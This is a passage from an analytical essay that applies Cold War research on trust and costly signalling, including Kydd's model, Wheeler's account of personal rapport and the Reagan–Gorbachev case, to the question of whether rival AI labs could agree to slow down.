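Janice Gross Stein, one of the reviewers, adds two counterexamples. Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, and Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, disliked each other intensely but, with a lot of American help, negotiated a peace that has lasted for decades. Donald Trump and the North Korean leader Kim Jong-un praised each other warmly and had met twice by early 2019, but reached no agreement on nuclear weapons.

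Wheeler replies that Begin did not read Sadat's visit to Jerusalem as a sign of peaceful intent, which is why President Carter had to mediate. He also suggests that Trump or Kim may have been faking their friendship to get a better deal. Both replies are reasonable, but in the first he concedes that a mediator can substitute for a personal bond. Sadat and Begin are therefore the more encouraging example for Altman and Amodei, who are unlikely to become friends.

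### Costly signals

The American political scientist Andrew Kydd offers an explanation that doesn't require the leaders to like each other. In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), he argues that a country that means well can prove it to a suspicious rival by making a sacrifice that a hostile country would be unwilling to make.

Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, set out his model with simple payoffs. Each side is either trustworthy, with the preferences of a trust dilemma, or hostile, with those of a prisoner's dilemma. For a trustworthy side, a deal that both keep is worth 2, cheating a partner who keeps it is worth 1, being cheated is worth −1, and no cooperation is worth 0. For a hostile side, cheating is worth 2 and a deal that both keep is worth 1, with the other values unchanged. Each side knows its own type but can only estimate the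 other's. With these payoffs, a trustworthy side should make a deal only if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to be trustworthy.

Suppose its estimate starts at one in three, and the rival then makes a concession. Bayes' rule gives the new estimate. If t is the old estimate, q the chance that a trustworthy rival would make the concession and r the chance that a hostile one would, the new estimate is

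tq / (tq + (1 − t)r).

In an example with invented numbers, 100 of 300 possible rivals are trustworthy and 200 are hostile. If 80% of the trustworthy rivals and 20% of the hostile ones would make the concession, then 80 trustworthy and 40 hostile rivals make it. The concession therefore raises the probability that a rival is trustworthy from 0.33 to 0.67 (80/120), which is enough for the deal to go ahead. Friendly words achieve little by comparison because hostile rivals can offer them about as easily as trustworthy ones.

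| What the rival does | Trustworthy rivals that would do it | Hostile rivals that would do it | Estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | | | 0.33 |
| Makes a friendly statement only | 95% | 90% | 0.35 |
| Makes a costly concession only | 80% | 20% | 0.67 |
| Makes two such concessions | 80% each time | 20% each time | 0.89 |

The last row assumes that the second concession is as informative as the first. Anthropic's six-week training delay belongs somewhere between the second and third rows, because a lab with worse intentions might also have delayed to protect its model from theft.

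A concession must also be small enough that a trustworthy side will risk it, but large enough that a hostile side won't make it just to cheat later, when more is at stake. Kydd models this with two deals, the first s times as large as the main one that follows. Suppose each side expects a trustworthy partner to cooperate in the first deal and a hostile one to cheat.

A trustworthy side that cooperates in the first deal can expect t(2s + 2) − (1 − t)s. If the partner is trustworthy, both deals succeed, and if not, it loses s and refuses the main deal. If it cheats in the first deal, it can expect only ts, because the partner will then refuse the main one. When t is below 0.5, cooperating is at least as good as long as

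s ≤ 2t / (1 − 2t).

A hostile side that cheats in the first deal can expect a payoff of 2ts. If it cooperates first and cheats in the main deal, it can expect t(s + 2) − (1 − t)s. Cheating in the first deal is at least as good when s ≥ 2t. Between these two limits, only a trustworthy side cooperates in the first deal, so cooperating proves that a side is trustworthy.

If t is one in three, the first deal has to be between 0.67 and 2 times the size of the main one. If t is one in ten, it has to be between 0.2 and 0.25 times the size. Some size always works, so Kydd concludes that trustworthy states can reassure each other however suspicious they are at the start. But the range is very narrow when trust is low, and real negotiators can't measure s, the relative size of the first deal, to the nearest 0.05.

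Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people at Purdue University, nearly all undergraduates, who played for small sums. As expected, trustworthy players made a larger share of the cooperative moves when the first deal was larger. Their share was less than 60% when the first deal was a fifth the size of the second, and nearly 85% when it was twice the size. Pairs of trustworthy players cooperated most in the second round when the first deal was medium-sized.

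However, the players cooperated much less than Kydd's theory predicted, so their initial distrust did more harm than the theory allows. When players started with a one-in-three chance of having a trustworthy partner, even moderate first deals left 60% to 80% of the trustworthy pairs in conflict. This is some evidence that a feud could block an agreement that both labs would have kept, though the players were students with only a dollar at stake and had no lawyers or inspectors to help them.

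Gorbachev's concessions fit Kydd's explanation that costly signals led the Americans to believe him. A leader planning to attack Western Europe would have been very unlikely to invite inspectors and destroy more than twice as many missiles as the other side. But Reagan gave up much less, so costly signals explain Gorbachev's trust in him much less well.

### Soviet decline

The American political scientists Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth attribute the Soviet retreat mainly to the economy, which was falling further behind the West and could not bear the cost of the arms race indefinitely. The Soviet Union therefore had strong reasons to retreat whoever led it. This structural explanation would mean that Gorbachev's friendship with Reagan had little effect on the outcome.

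Economic decline can also make a deal possible even if the leaders' opinions of each other stay the same. In the earlier pact example, the threshold was 0.67 when continuing the race was worth 4 to a lab. If the race becomes more painful and that value drops to 2, the threshold falls to 2/(2 + 2), or 0.5. A leader who distrusts his rival as much as before may then find the risk worth taking.

Wheeler and colleagues accept that Soviet decline mattered and doubt that Gorbachev could have won support at home without it, but they don't think it determined what he did. They think Viktor Grishin and Grigory Romanov, his closest competitors for the leadership in 1985, would probably have continued the confrontation even though they would have inherited the same economy. This is plausible, but it is a guess, since neither man became leader.

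American strength is a related explanation. Kieninger reports Shultz's view that the Soviet Union would not reduce its missiles unless NATO first put pressure on it by deploying its own. Wittner, in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, notes that Gorbachev, Dobrynin and Gorbachev's aide Anatoly Chernyaev all denied being overawed by American power. Their denials are weak evidence, because defeated politicians seldom admit they were frightened.

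Wheeler's explanation would be stronger if records from the time showed Gorbachev justifying a specific concession by what he had learned about Reagan in person. Kydd's would be stronger if Americans who had never met Gorbachev changed their minds after his costly acts but not after his speeches. Brooks and Wohlforth's would be stronger if Soviet concessions had closely followed the economic figures and hardliners had ended up recommending them too.

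The record supports a mixture of explanations. Gorbachev had reason to want a deal because the Soviet Union was in decline, and his concessions gave suspicious Americans a reason to accept one. Rapport may best explain why he kept pursuing a deal after Reykjavik with so little in return, although he also told his critics that retreating would strengthen the American hardliners.

### From missiles to models

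Writers who apply this history to AI have mostly had governments in mind. In 2023, half a century after his back channel, Kissinger and Graham Allison wrote an article about AI arms control. Katzke and Futerman cite it among the arguments for international cooperation. They conclude that a treaty against superintelligence could work, because states have verified agreements about weapons that were easy to tell apart from civilian technology and had little to do with the rest of the economy. They expect a government's superintelligence project to meet both conditions.

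A frontier lab meets neither condition. It sells its most capable models to millions of customers, and the chips that serve them can also train the next model. Inspectors could count missiles, and the INF Treaty permitted none, so finding one would have proved a violation. A data centre's power use doesn't reveal whether it is serving customers or training a new model. Finding out takes the kind of access that Amodei wants for embedded evaluators, so the INF Treaty is a better model for a slowdown than SALT I. If Wheeler is right that such access requires some trust beforehand, the labs may not be able to replace trust entirely with inspection.

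The number of parties also differs. The test ban could survive France and China refusing to join and continuing to test in the atmosphere because the superpowers were so far ahead. The frontier labs and their Chinese competitors are much closer together, so holdouts could catch up while a pact between OpenAI and Anthropic was in force.

Antitrust law may prohibit AI companies from making a kind of pact that governments can lawfully sign. But a court can order a company to obey legal limits, whereas nobody could compel the Soviet Union to keep a treaty.

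Even a trusted leader may be unable to deliver what he promises. Trust between the Indian and Pakistani prime ministers was of little use when Pakistan's army would not cooperate. A chief executive who sincerely promised to slow down could similarly find that his board, investors or staff disagreed. Amodei and his co-founders together hold most of the votes at Anthropic, so a rival has less reason to worry about this with him than with Altman.

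After running simulation games, Gruetzemacher and colleagues came to believe that good outcomes often depend on rival governments guaranteeing each other's autonomy, much as Reagan's officials had decided not to undermine the Soviet system. Labs might similarly assure each other that none would use a slowdown to poach a rival's researchers or take over its contracts. They could not lawfully promise each other all of this, so a government would have to write at least some of the protection into its rules.

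Small reciprocal steps transfer more easily from states to companies. *Trust and Missed Opportunities in International Relations* recommends a series of agreements that let each side test the other's good faith without risking much. The labs have done some of this by testing each other's released models and sharing warnings. By Kydd's reasoning, though, those steps may have involved too little sacrifice to prove much, and the next one should involve enough that a lab planning to cheat would rather not take it.

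The largest difference from the AI companies is in the leaders' personal history. Reagan and Gorbachev had never worked together, and each began with a lower opinion of the other's political system than of the other man. Reagan wrote in his memoirs that he had long believed he could break down mistrust if he could get a Soviet leader "in a room alone". When they met, they could still learn new things about each other, and most of what they learned was good.

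Altman and Amodei used to work together, so a few hours of friendly conversation would add little to what each already believes about the other from experience. Reagan and Gorbachev first met at their summits, which makes those summits a poor guide to what a meeting between Altman and Amodei could achieve. Kennedy and Khrushchev are a closer comparison, because they agreed to the test ban less than a year after Kennedy caught Khrushchev lying about the missiles in Cuba.
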